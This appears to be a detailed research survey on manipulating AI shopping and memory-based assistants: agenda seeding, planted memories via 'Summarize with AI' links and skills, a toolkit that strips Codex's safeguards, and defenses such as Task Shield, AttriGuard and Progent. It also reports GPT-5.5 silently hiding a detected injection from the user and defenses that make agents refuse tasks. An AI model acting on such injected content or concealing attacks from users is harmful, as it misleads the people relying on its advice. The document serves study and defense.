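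For comparison, the researchers also tried three pages that promoted the target directly, with and without a command to AI assistants. The table shows how often the agent's report put the target first, out of 100 runs per cell.

| Attacker's three pages | 18 ordinary pages on the product type | 6 ordinary pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Direct promotion | 0% | 6% |
| Direct promotion with a command | 5% | 1% |
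| Agenda seeding | 16% | 28% |

The agents read the promotional pages in every run and cited them in almost every one, but they sided with the other sources, most of which contradicted the promotion. No ordinary page contradicted the invented measure, because none mentioned it. The invented substance relies on the same lack of contradicting pages.

With agenda seeding, the agents searched for the new measure in 72% of runs where ordinary pages were plentiful and 88% where they were scarce. These searches explained only part of the effect. When the researchers removed the buying guide and kept the two pages about the measure, the target still came first in 10.0% of runs for one model and 18.8% for the other, compared with 12.5% and 27.5% with the guide. Ordinary searches about the product often found the test results without the guide.

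Almost every report mentioned the new measure, but the models differed in how often they put it first. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash mentioned it in every report but put it first in only 2.5% of runs with plentiful pages and 7.5% with scarce ones. Qwen3.8-Flash put it first in 22.5% and 47.5% of runs, respectively, and Kimi-K3 did so in 30% in both settings. Counting only mentions would have made these models seem about equally vulnerable.

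Luo and colleagues then tested four defenses on the Qwen and DeepSeek models, which together put the target first in 20.0% of undefended runs.

| Defense | Target first under agenda seeding | Correct choice with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 100% |
| Discard pages that contain commands to an AI | 20.0% | 100% |
| Discard follow-up searches that stray from the question | 20.0% | 100% |
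| Tell the agent to cross-check its sources | 8.8% | 86.2% |
| Mark evidence found by following up one site's idea | 15.0% | 100% |

The command detector caught every page with a command and none of the agenda-seeding pages. Cross-checking worked largely by making the agent decline to choose, and the agent also declined in 12.5% of runs with no attack. Marking single-source ideas avoided that problem, but an attacker who promoted the measure on a second site almost cancelled the benefit. These figures show that the attack is feasible, but they don't estimate how often it would succeed on commercial products. One model wrote all the ordinary pages, the search engine was a simple one, and the researchers turned off the models' extended reasoning.

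### Four candidate tests for manipulation

Every product page is meant to influence buyers, so a detector that flagged pages for that alone would flag honest advertising. The table applies four possible criteria for an influence payload to four cases.

| Case | Instructs the model? | Hidden from people? | False? | Without the user's consent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advertisement | No | No | Usually not | Debatable, since shoppers expect advertising |
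| Hidden command | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Fake review | No | The text is visible, but not its true author | Yes | Yes |
| Invented substance | No | The text is visible, but not its purpose | The listing is true and the planted pages are false | Yes |

One criterion is whether the text contains **an instruction to the model**. This follows from the definition of prompt injection and is the easiest criterion to check. It flags the hidden command and not the advertisement, but it misses the fake review and the invented substance. It also flags harmless text, such as a forum's request that AI visitors include a fixed word in their reply.

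**Concealment.** Hiding text from people suggests that its author expects them to object to it. But some hidden text is legitimate, such as descriptions for blind people who use screen readers, and visible text can also contain commands. Visibility also protects users less than it once did, because a shopper who has an assistant read a page may never open it, and can miss visible text as easily as hidden text.

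**Falsehood** is a criterion that consumer law and marketplace rules already rely on. Davidson and colleagues surveyed the listing policies of 15 shopping, job and rental platforms, using Claude Opus 4.8 to classify the rules and checking samples themselves. All 15 require sellers to describe their own offerings truthfully. The criterion covers the fake review but not a command, which is neither true nor false. In the invented-substance case, the marketplace sees only the listing, which is true. The false claims are on other sites, and someone has to connect them to the listing even though those pages may not name the seller.

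A user who asks for a comparison expects the assistant to work from the user's needs, not a seller's. But lack of consent is too imprecise a criterion for manipulation, because nobody agrees in advance to each advertisement an assistant reads. *Manifest-Assisted Retrieval in Artificial Intelligence Search* (Qian, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a more precise one. It holds the underlying facts fixed and defines ranking manipulation as a change in the ranking that is caused by content under an attacker's control and violates the user's stated criteria. A command that moved Tessel to first place would count as manipulation if the user had asked for the quietest machine and Tessel was the loudest.

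Agenda seeding exploits the fact that users rarely state all their criteria. But an honest reviewer may also introduce a new criterion, for example by pointing out that the filter matters to someone with allergies. The invented substance is difficult to classify for another reason. A user who wants a safe product would approve of the assistant's rule, which was to avoid something harmful, but the assistant applied it to false evidence. Qian and colleagues put such cases in a separate category, evidence poisoning, in which a false or selectively chosen claim changes the answer without any instruction.

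Davidson and colleagues suggest a different dividing line, between claims that a reader can assess and reject and content that exploits how the reader processes information. Advertisers already exploit people this way, for instance with artificial scarcity, but an attacker targeting an AI agent can rehearse against the same model many times before publishing. The researchers concede that the boundary is unclear for content tuned to how an agent weighs legitimate evidence.

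No single criterion sorts all four cases correctly, but a combination does better. Text is manipulative if it gives the model a command without authority or supplies fabricated evidence, wherever that evidence is published. Concealment is a sign of intent but is not required. Under this rule, true, visible and one-sided claims count as persuasion, even when they sway an assistant more than they should. In such cases, the assistant needs to weigh the claims better.

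### Where security teams, search platforms and marketers draw the line

Security teams focus on the instruction. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) classifies it as an attack to hide commands in "Summarize with AI" buttons so that an assistant will remember a company as trustworthy. This classification does not depend on whether the company is legitimate or its products are good. Microsoft calls an assistant biased this way "compromised".

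Search platforms judge both the technique and its purpose. Google defines spam to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" and may demote or remove offending sites. Its rules forbid hidden text placed solely to manipulate search engines, but allow hidden text for screen readers. According to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026), Google added the wording about AI responses on 15 May 2026 to clarify the scope of its existing rules. The wording is broad enough to cover the pages about an invented substance, but it applies only to Google Search. It does not bind a marketplace that hosts the truthful listing or an assistant that uses another search engine.

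Microsoft's search engine Bing banned prompt injection on web pages in 2024, with removal from its results as a possible penalty, according to Search Engine Land's *Prompt injection added to Bing Webmaster Guidelines*. Search Engine Journal describes a broader rewrite of the guidelines in February 2026. The new version recognizes generative engine optimization, the practice of preparing content so that AI answers will draw on it, and advises site owners to state facts directly and keep each page to one topic. It also restricts "artificially engineered language", including content designed to trigger citations or AI responses. Both provisions concern text written to get into an AI answer, so the difference between permitted and restricted text is whether it also informs a reader, which is harder to judge automatically than whether it contains a command.

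Some marketing agencies have publicly sided with the platforms. Winsome Marketing's *That "Summarize with AI" Button May Be Quietly Poisoning Your Chatbot's Memory* calls the hidden prompts manipulation and notes that dozens of legitimate companies use them. Outrank's *Google Updates Spam Policies To Cover AI Search Responses* blames the tighter rules on a wave of online advice about how to "force" content into AI answers. SEO Sherpa's *Google Just Closed the AI Search Loophole That Gurus Have Been Selling* makes a similar criticism in its title. These agencies have a commercial reason to distinguish their services from spam, and their statements don't show how other marketers behave.

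None of the 15 platforms in Davidson and colleagues' survey forbids sellers from manipulating the AI agents that read their listings. The researchers propose a rule against content engineered to steer or hijack an agent, which would cover the invented substance even though the listing is true. They acknowledge that a platform could not practically check what every listing might lead an agent to search for, and recommend spot checks as a deterrent.

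## How a planted memory biases later conversations

Suppose the planted comment tells the assistant to store a note that the user prefers Tessel, and a month later the user asks which vacuum cleaner to buy as a wedding present. The note can affect that answer only if it gets through three stages:

- writing, in which the assistant's software saves the note in persistent memory;
- retrieval, in which the software places the note in the model's input during the later conversation;
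- use, in which the note changes the model's answer.

Each stage depends on the one before it, so the chance of a biased answer is a product:

P(biased answer) = P(written) × P(retrieved, if written) × P(used, if retrieved)

The attack remains in the later conversation only as a short statement about the user's taste, which looks just like the preferences the user really expressed. An investigator who checks only the pages the assistant read that day will find nothing wrong.

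### How assistants store and retrieve memories

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik et al., 2026) describes two main ways that assistants write memories. With tool-based memory, which ChatGPT uses, the model that talks to the user also decides what to save and calls a memory tool to save it. With a separate memory manager, a second model reads each exchange after the assistant has answered and extracts facts worth keeping. Mem0, an open-source memory system, is a popular example of the second approach.

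A separate memory manager is harder for an attacker to reach. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, the manager received the user's question and the assistant's answer, but not the document the user had attached. A planted note could enter memory only if the assistant repeated it in the answer and the manager then saved it. But defenders won't find the write in the assistant's own activity log, because the assistant makes no tool call.

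Systems also differ in which memories they give the model. ChatGPT includes every stored memory in the model's input. Some other systems retrieve only the memories closest in meaning to the user's question, and others have a second model pick the relevant ones. A note about Tessel would be in the input of every ChatGPT conversation, including one about tax, but a selective system would probably retrieve it only when the user asked about something like cleaning or shopping.

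### Attempts on real users

Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are designed to plant a memory in the user's assistant, which Microsoft calls recommendation poisoning. Each button links to an assistant's website, with a prompt in the address. When the user clicks, the assistant opens and runs the prompt, which asks for a summary of the page and also tells the assistant to remember the company, typically as a "trusted source". The prompt arrives in the user's turn, so no tag shows the assistant that somebody else wrote it.

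Microsoft reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Every prompt contained wording meant to make the effect last, and the most aggressive ones were written to save whole passages of marketing copy to memory.

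The companies did not need much skill to do this. Microsoft traced the practice to ready-made tools such as CiteMET, a free package of code for adding the buttons to a website. Promoters advertise these tools as a "growth hack" for getting AI assistants to cite a site. Microsoft also points out that many of these sites have comment sections, and an assistant that has learned to treat a site as reliable may treat strangers' comments there as reliable too, which the companies may not intend.

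These figures count attempts. Microsoft used a fictional website to show that a click could add an entry to an assistant's memory, but it did not report how often the 50 prompts succeeded or how much any recommendation changed afterwards. It says that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviors reported earlier no longer work in its own Copilot. Its account of a finance chief who signs a large cloud contract based on poisoned advice is hypothetical. The sample consists of links sent by email, so it cannot be used to estimate how many websites carry the buttons.

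An attacker can bypass memory by changing a file of standing instructions that an agent already trusts. In *Prompt Adware* (November 2026), the security company Check Point described such a case involving Haiou, a toolkit for removing the safety restrictions from OpenAI's coding agent Codex. According to *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk* (Drimel, 2026), Haiou also alters Codex's global instructions so that an ordinary greeting makes the agent advertise a particular AI gateway, a service that connects users to AI models.

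Check Point found signs that the developer had also experimented with Anthropic's Claude Code, but in Check Point's tests, Claude Code recognized the injection and declined to follow it. Check Point did not observe Haiou stealing data and has no indication that the advertised gateway is malicious. Drimel warns that the same mechanism could bias technical advice without the user's knowledge. That is plausible, but this case is evidence only of an advertisement in reply to "hello", which is easy to notice.

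### Success rates at each stage

Pulipaka and colleagues measured what Microsoft's count leaves out. They attached a payload to documents such as news articles, legal filings and patents, then asked an assistant an ordinary question about each document. In 500 cases, the payload was meant to plant a memory that would change later conversations, for example by promoting a brand, shifting a political view or inventing a fact about the user. In another 200 cases, the memory was meant to cause an action.

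The later stages used new conversations without the original document, one hundred related to the planted memory and one hundred unrelated. A conversation about choosing a drink would count as related to a memory about a favorite drinks brand, as long as the user's questions did not give away the attacker's aim. The table shows the results for memories meant to change conversations. Its last two columns cover only related conversations, and the retrieval figures come from a system in which a second model selects the memories.

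| Model | Written, memory tool | Written, separate manager | Retrieved | Used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 94% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 92% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 91% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 90% | 83% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 91% | 78% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 95% | 85% |

The models rank differently on saving planted memories than on using them. GPT-5.4 saved almost every planted memory but used them least. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved them least often, but once a planted memory was in its input, it used that memory more often than either GPT model did. Testing only whether assistants save planted memories is therefore a poor way to predict which ones will give biased advice.

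How often a memory tool saves a planted memory depends heavily on the payload. With a simpler payload from earlier research, the memory tools of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 saved it in only 3.0% and 4.2% of cases, and Claude's never did. A developer who tested only that payload would have concluded that all three were nearly safe.

The save rates also depend on the software around the model. GPT-5.5 saved planted memories much less often when the researchers presented documents and memory tools in the style of Claude's or Gemini's software. When a separate model managed the memory, the choice of manager mattered more than the choice of assistant. Given the same conversations, five managers saved between 24.3% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 63.8% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) of the planted memories. The table's manager column used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so a more cautious manager would probably lower those figures.

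With a memory tool, all six models saved memories meant to influence conversations more readily than memories meant to cause actions. The difference was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 64.2% versus 6.5%. Pulipaka and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models wary of explicit instructions to steal data, while a statement of preference looks like normal information about the user. If so, safety training protects less against memories meant to influence conversations than against those meant to cause actions.

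Users often aren't told about failed attempts to plant a memory. When nothing was saved, Claude Sonnet 4.6 openly refused in 42% of cases. In one, it told the user that the document had tried to make it remember a fire risk in a well-known brand of vacuum cleaner. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 silently ignored the payload in about 95% of such cases. In one run, GPT-5.5 identified the injection in its private reasoning but didn't mention it in its answer, so the user would have had no reason to avoid the document in future.

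Warnings in the system prompt helped some models far more than others. A short warning against saving memories based on a document cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate to zero but left GPT-5.5's at 94.6%. A warning that the researchers refined automatically lowered GPT-5.5's rate to 1.2% and Kimi K2.6's to 6.2%. When they then adapted the payload to that warning, the rates rose to 15.2% and 64.6%, respectively.

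The model that selects memories retrieved the planted one in 90% to 95% of related conversations and 3% to 8% of unrelated ones. A system that always returned the 15 closest matches from a store of 40 to 60 memories included the planted one in 34% to 44% of unrelated conversations. Returning only the five closest cut this to between 3% and 6%, and the system still retrieved the planted memory almost as often in related conversations.

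To measure use separately from retrieval, the researchers put the planted memory in the model's input every time. It influenced 42% to 85% of related conversations but only 0% to 6% of unrelated ones. A judge model rated the influence on four levels, and these figures count every conversation rated above the lowest. Even an assistant that loads all its memories therefore seldom brings up Tessel in a conversation about tax. The bias is harder to notice because the brand appears mostly where a brand recommendation is appropriate.

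Pulipaka and colleagues attribute the high rates in related conversations to the memory's resemblance to useful context. Assistants keep memories to tailor their answers, and they can treat a planted preference like a real one. Memories promoting a product or brand had the highest average use across related and unrelated conversations together, at 41.5%, followed by invented personal facts at 40.0%. Models often treated a false health condition or financial difficulty as a firm requirement, so a harmful entry need not name the target. For example, a false note about a dust allergy that never mentions Tessel could still change which vacuum cleaner an assistant recommends.

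### Multiplying the stages

For GPT-5.5 with a memory tool, the separate rates for related conversations give:

0.998 × 0.92 × 0.54 ≈ 0.50

An attack is therefore estimated to bias about half of the related conversations. Pulipaka and colleagues also followed the same 100 cases through all three stages. GPT-5.5 saved all 100 planted memories, the selecting model retrieved 95, and 58 influenced the conversation. This end-to-end rate of 58% is about eight percentage points above the estimate.

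Most of the gap comes from the last stage. Replacing the separate rates with the joint ones, one at a time, adds 0.1 points for writing, 1.6 for retrieval and 6.7 for use. The separate use rate, 54%, covers all 100 conversations because the researchers supplied the memory in each, while the joint rate, 61.1% (58 out of 95), covers only those in which the selecting model chose it. That model probably leaves out memories that have little to do with the conversation, which GPT-5.5 would tend to ignore anyway.

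This cannot be the whole explanation. With every memory in the input, retrieval was perfect, but the end-to-end rate was 54.0%, lower than with selection. Even if the five omitted memories had all been useless to the attacker, 54 successes out of 95 would make only 56.8%. The selecting model also removes other memories, which may make the planted one more prominent, but chance could equally explain the rest, because with 100 conversations the 54% has a margin of about ten points either way.

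The joint rate also exceeded the product for the other four models the researchers followed through all three stages. The difference was about two percentage points for GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6, eight for Gemini 3.1 Pro and twelve for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Multiplying rates from separate tests gives a reasonable first estimate, but it was consistently a little low in this study.

The 58% rate for GPT-5.5 applies to users who have already given the assistant a document containing a strong payload and who later raise a related subject, not to users in general. In unrelated conversations, the end-to-end rate with selection was at most 1% for all five models. The researchers also took 25 attacks that had succeeded in their simulation and tried them on the public websites of ChatGPT, Claude and Kimi. The planted memory appeared in 24 cases for ChatGPT, 24 for Claude and 22 for Kimi. Because the researchers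 chose attacks known to work, these counts are not comparable with the writing rates in the table.

### Bias from comments that contain no instruction

The payloads in that study instructed the assistant to save something. *MEMORY Wins All* (Seo, Choi and colleagues, 2027) shows that text without instructions can also bias a memory. It studies personal agents that summarize social media for their users. The attacker posts comments that favor one brand, politician or side of a rumor, phrased as ordinary opinions. The attacker also publishes a skill, an add-on with instructions for a task, which the user installs to produce a daily summary. The skill's rules lead the agent to save the attacker's comments in its memory file.

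The researchers tested seven models in OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on the user's own computer, and compared each model's answers with the planted memory to its answers with a clean memory. In product recommendations, GPT-5.5 favored the attacker's brand in 98% of answers with the planted memory and 39% without it, so the memory accounts for 59 percentage points. The other six models favored the brand in 97% to 100% of answers with the planted memory, up from between 11% and 47% without it.

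The comments had little effect without the skill. When DeepSeek V4 Flash summarized the same posts without the skill's selection rule and recording format, 22% of its recommendations favored the attacker's brand, compared with 27% with a clean memory. With the selection rule, which put the comments into memory, the rate rose to 83%. Adding the recording format, which linked each record to relevant future questions, raised it to 100%.

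On celebrity rumors, the selection rule alone produced 14% agreement with the attacker, below the clean figure of 45%, and adding the format raised agreement to 99%. The agent had stored the opinions but made little use of them until the record indicated when they were relevant. In both results, the threat is limited because the attacker needs the user to install a particular skill, just as Haiou's developer needed people to install a toolkit.

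A planted memory's influence also depends on how the model would answer without it. Seo and colleagues planted records about 200 well-known conspiracy claims. All the answers agreed with the record when it rejected the claim, as the model already did, but only 28% agreed when it supported the claim. Agreement with the supporting records rose to 63% when the researchers replaced recognizable names with invented ones. Product recommendations are more vulnerable to planted memories than factual questions because they seldom have one right answer, and the model has no prior view to weigh against a memory about a brand it has never encountered, such as Tessel.

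The planted memory also biased text written on the user's behalf. GPT-5.5 was fairly resistant when summarizing some kinds of email, but when it drafted emails for users who had expressed no view, at least 93% of the drafts leaned toward the attacker's position. When the user had stated the opposite view, the memory weakened that view in 87% to 100% of drafts, depending on the subject. Users who send these drafts pass the bias on to people who have never used the assistant.

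### How long a planted memory lasts

OpenClaw includes its memory file in the system prompt, so Seo and colleagues expect a planted record to have an effect as long as it stays in the file. In systems that retrieve memories selectively, the effect may fade as other memories accumulate. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested this by planting one instruction in a tool result and letting the agent continue with ordinary tasks, in some runs for as many as 60 sessions.

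The attacker's goals in this benchmark were actions in office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, so the rates at which agents followed the instruction are weak evidence about recommendations. The storage and retrieval results apply more widely because they depend mainly on how each memory system processes text. The table gives the results for GPT-5.6-Luna when all the tasks in a run were of one type and the payload was not tuned to the memory system.

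| Memory system | What it keeps | Instruction stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Followed in later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% |
| Memora | Linked facts and past episodes | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% |
| Letta | Layers of memory with a permanent core | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% |
| Graphiti | A network of entities and relations | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% |

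Four of the systems stored the instruction nearly every time but differed widely in how often they retrieved it. In one run, Graphiti stored the instruction word for word, but the facts it returned for later tasks omitted it. Finding a payload in a memory store is therefore good evidence of an attack but weak evidence that the attack has had any effect.

Yang and colleagues distinguish two ways a payload can last. In persistence, the system keeps retrieving the entry it originally wrote. In propagation, the payload spreads to other entries, for example when an agent follows the instruction and the system then saves a record of what the agent did. Persistence was more common, but in 18% to 40% of the sessions where the payload resurfaced, depending on the system, at least one retrieved entry was a later copy. Deleting the original entry would no longer have removed the instruction. With payloads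 tuned to each memory system, the share of such sessions rose to between 37% and 63%.

A biased recommendation could plausibly spread in the same way, although the benchmark did not test this. If a planted note leads the assistant to recommend Tessel and the user asks a few follow-up questions, the system may save a new memory that the user is considering a Tessel. Because that memory is accurate, someone cleaning up the memory store would have no obvious reason to delete it, and it would still bias the next conversation toward Tessel.

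In longer runs that mixed the four types of task, agents using A-MEM, Graphiti, Mem0 and Memora followed the instruction less often after the thirtieth later session than in the first ten. Agents using Letta followed it about 15% of the time throughout, probably because Letta's core memory is present in every session.

Yang and colleagues repeated the mixed runs after filling each memory with about 48 harmless conversations, which further weakened the planted instruction's effect. The systems stored the instruction about as often as before but retrieved it much less often. Letta's retrieval rate fell from 55.7% to 7.9%, and its agents never followed the instruction in a later task. A new user's assistant may therefore be easier to bias than one with a long history, at least where the system retrieves memories selectively.

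The attack remained harmful in the other four systems despite the dilution. With Memora, agents followed the instruction in only 5.3% of later tasks, but it affected at least one task in 45.2% of runs. Someone inspecting a single session would usually have found nothing wrong.

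## How injections that trigger actions are detected

A comment that tells an assistant to email the user's tax return can do harm only through a tool call. The call has a name, such as "send email", and arguments, here an outside address and an attached file. If the software runs the call, a new message appears in the user's sent folder. A defender can look for the attack in the call before it runs or in the changed state of the account afterwards.

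The software between the model and its tools can hold back a tool call until the call has been checked. *StepGuard* (2026), for example, places a separate guard model there. Checking the call depends less on the attacker's wording than classifying incoming text does. If an injected comment is meant to make the model email the attacker, the email has to go to the attacker's address however the comment is worded.

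### Does the call serve the user's request?

One kind of check compares each proposed call with what the user asked for. *The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to list the user's tasks. The same model then extracts every instruction in the tool results and every step the assistant proposes, and scores from 0 to 1 how much each one contributes to each user task. The software adds up an instruction's scores and treats the instruction as misaligned only if the total is zero.

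Emailing a tax return doesn't help the user choose a vacuum cleaner, so Task Shield would block the call and remind the assistant of the user's question. It could also flag the comment earlier, when the assistant first reads the page.

Task Shield cut the success rate of the strongest attack from 47.69% to 2.07% with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the benchmark of tool-using assistants. It also raised the share of users' own tasks that the assistant completed during the attack from 50.08% to 69.79%. The defense was weakest in banking, where 6.25% of attacks still succeeded. Jia and colleagues ran each task only once.

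Task Shield's checking model reads the same untrusted text as the assistant, so an injection might mislead both. Google Chrome reduces this risk with a separate model called the User Alignment Critic. According to Google Cloud, the critic receives only the metadata of a proposed action and can veto actions that don't match the user's goal. The planted comment would be unlikely to affect the critic, which never reads the page. Google names user reviews as one place where such injections appear, but the harms it lists are unwanted actions, such as payments and data theft.

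### Would the call happen without the untrusted text?

Another kind of check tests what caused the call. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, start from the idea that a user's request should be enough to explain a legitimate call, with web pages supplying only facts and details. They define the control effect of a call as the change in its log-probability when the untrusted text loses its power to steer the assistant:

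control effect = log P(call | original text) − log P(call | text without steering)

Suppose the assistant has a 60% chance of sending the tax return after reading the comment, and a 0.3% chance if the comment can't steer it. The control effect is log(0.6 ÷ 0.003), or about 5.3 using natural logarithms. A search for vacuum cleaner reviews is about equally likely in both cases, so its control effect is close to zero.

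Most commercial models don't reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard approximates the comparison by running the step twice:

1. The assistant reads the original text and proposes a call.
2. Another model rewrites the untrusted text to keep its information but weaken its commands. A sentence telling the reader to send a report becomes a statement that the text mentions sending a report.
3. The assistant's model chooses its next step again, using the rewritten text and the same record of past actions.
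4. The software runs the original call only if an equivalent call appears the second time. If the tool is the same but the arguments differ, a judge model decides whether the call still fits the user's request.

In the second run, the assistant reads that a comment mentions emailing a tax return, and it continues comparing vacuum cleaners. It makes no email call, so AttriGuard blocks the original one and returns a warning. The search for the tax return in the user's files should fail the same test before the assistant tries to send the email.

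AttriGuard reduced the success rate to 0% for all four standard attacks on AgentDojo. Without a defense, those attacks succeeded 16.9% of the time on average against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 15.5% against Llama 3.3 70B. However, the extra run increased the average task time from 11.5 to 32.4 seconds with Gemini and from 14.2 to 41.2 seconds with Llama. The two runs are also more likely to differ for reasons unrelated to an attack when tasks are long, and Llama completed about 20% fewer of the travel tasks with AttriGuard on. *CausalArmor* (2026) limits the overhead of a similar check by cleaning the text only when an untrusted passage influences a sensitive action more than the user's request does.

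Detectors often do worse against attackers who adapt to them. In a test against such attackers, AttriGuard let through 6.6% of attacks with Gemini and 9.8% with Llama. In every successful attack, the injected goal could pass for part of the user's task. Most of these attacks tried to make the agent visit a particular website. Reading one more page is a normal step in research, so the agent would do it without a command. An influence payload can also pass for part of the task and needs no command.

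### A permission rule outside the model

Both of those checks rely on a model's judgment at some point. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead compares each tool call with a written policy, and no model takes part in the decision. Every rule in the policy names a tool, allows or forbids its use, and can set conditions on the arguments. For the vacuum cleaner question, a policy might allow only web searches and page reading. Progent blocks any call that matches no rule, so it would stop the email even if the comment had led the assistant to try to send it.

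A language model does write the policy, but it writes the first version from the user's request, before the assistant has read any untrusted text. Some tasks later turn out to need more permissions, so the model can propose changes. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions exactly, then tests whether the new policy P′ stays within the old policy P:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A(P) is the set of all calls that P allows. If the condition holds, the change adds no permissions, and Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise, the change needs approval. If the comment caused the policy-writing model to request access to email, the user could see that request while asking about vacuum cleaners.

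A careless user might still approve a harmful policy change. Shi and colleagues simulated such a user by having Progent accept every request, and the attack success rate on AgentDojo with GPT-4o still fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. When a person reviewed the policies, the rate fell to zero. Only 6% of policy changes needed approval, which helps because people who see constant requests tend to stop reading them.

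### Scoring attacks from the final state

All these results come from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which has four simulated settings: an office workspace, Slack, travel booking and banking. Each setting has data that tools can read and change, such as an inbox, a calendar or an account balance. The first version contained 97 user tasks. Pairing them with attackers' goals from the same setting gave 629 security cases.

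For each attacker's goal, a short program checks whether the attack succeeded, using the assistant's output and the state of the environment before and after the run. If the goal were to steal the user's tax return, the program could check whether the outbox contained a new message to the attacker's address with the file attached. Another program checks whether the assistant completed the user's task. Debenedetti and colleagues chose fixed programs over a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the assistant might also fool the model judging it.

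This scoring also shows when a defense stops attacks but makes the assistant complete fewer tasks. For example, one detector aborted the run whenever it suspected an injection, which reduced the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed under attack from about 50% to 21%.

AgentDojo's standard injections are now too old to be of much use for testing newer models such as GPT-5.6-Luna, which resisted all 40 that Chang and colleagues tried. *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, June 2026) introduced a newer benchmark, StakeBench, which tests agents that shop through a web browser. Its 264 cases are set in a simulated online shop. The attacker can write only what an ordinary reviewer or seller could, such as reviews, ratings and product details. For comparison, some cases place the injection in the user's own message.

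The researchers tested two browser agents, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, each with two models from 2025. They ran every case three times with each combination of agent and model, 3,168 runs in total. The table shows the results for injections in the shop's content.

| Agent and model | Attack succeeded | User's task disrupted |
|---|---|---|
| NanoBrowser with GPT-5 | 41.7% | 22.9% |
| NanoBrowser with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.6% | 37.0% |
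| BrowserUse with GPT-5 | 53.0% | 19.2% |
| BrowserUse with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.9% | 45.3% |

The two columns are separate because an attack can succeed while the user still gets what they asked for. Attacks on users succeeded in about half of the runs but disrupted the user's task in fewer than 19%. Checking only whether the order had gone through would miss many successful attacks. Attacks on sellers, such as distorting reviews of their products, succeeded more often than attacks on users and disrupted the task about twice as often.

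In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues varied how closely the attacker's goal resembled the user's. When the attacker wanted the agent to buy a different product of the same type, the attack succeeded in 70.8% of runs with BrowserUse and 79.2% with NanoBrowser, and it seldom disrupted the task. When the attacker wanted a different type of product, the success rates fell to 30.6% and 27.8%.

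In one small test, the researchers added false promotional cues, without any text, to the picture of a 15-pack of Diet Pepsi. The agents then chose that pack 76.7% of the time, up from 10%, although any single purchase would have looked normal.

StakeBench uses GPT-5 to judge whether each attack succeeded, based on the record of the run and the final state of the shop. GPT-5's verdicts matched those of human reviewers 90.7% of the time, so some individual results are probably wrong. The benchmark covers one shop and tests no defenses.

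### An independent test of Progent

Narisetty and colleagues reran Progent on AgentDojo in June 2026. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both to run the agent and to write the policies. The table shows averages over three runs.

| Setting | Attack success, no defense → Progent | User tasks completed under attack, no defense → Progent |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% → 1.9% | 31.9% → 31.9% |
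| Slack | 58.3% → 10.8% | 47.5% → 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0.0% → 0.0% | 56.3% → 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% → 4.2% | 45.2% → 27.1% |

Progent cut the mean attack success rate to about a sixth of the undefended agent's rate. The workspace results don't measure Progent's protection, because the undefended agent already ignored every injection there. With those results excluded, Progent cut the mean from about 39% to 6%, a similar proportion.

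Progent left the agent about as useful as before in the original tests, but made it much less useful in the rerun. The agent completed fewer than half as many Slack tasks, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls. Some of the drop in successful attacks may have happened because the agent got less done. A small model probably also writes worse policies than GPT-4o, which wrote them in the original study.

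Narisetty and colleagues used only the first eight user tasks in each setting and left out the travel setting because the agent got stuck in long loops. This gave 40 attack cases per run for Slack. The three runs repeated the same cases, so their close agreement shows that the result is repeatable but not that it would hold for other tasks or stronger models. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, a company whose security tools use the same approach.

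Other defenses have similar drawbacks. Wang and colleagues tested eight defenses for their survey, *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, and found none that was trustworthy, useful and fast at once. Some of those that control actions cost up to three times as much to run as an undefended agent, and others refused so early that the agent could not finish complex tasks. Wang and colleagues also argue that common benchmarks make strict defenses look better than they are, because most benchmark tasks spell out everything in the user's request, while real users often want an assistant to act on what it finds in a file or message.

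### When there is no call to block

When the planted comment contains an instruction to favor Tessel instead, every tool call serves the user's request and would also occur without the comment. A policy that allows searching and reading allows all of these calls.

These checks mostly ignore the assistant's answer, which is where a biased recommendation appears. AttriGuard examines a step only if it contains a tool call, and otherwise passes the answer straight to the user. In their paper, He and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that work only through text, and give a biased paper review as an example. They removed 62 of AgentDojo's 944 attack cases because each either worked only through text or involved a user who had handed the decision to an untrusted document. AttriGuard's 0% attack success rate therefore doesn't cover these cases.

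Task Shield checks the assistant's prose as well as its tool calls, but it flags only instructions that contribute nothing to the user's task. If a user wants help choosing a vacuum cleaner, an injected instruction to recommend a particular model contributes to that task, so Task Shield would not flag it.

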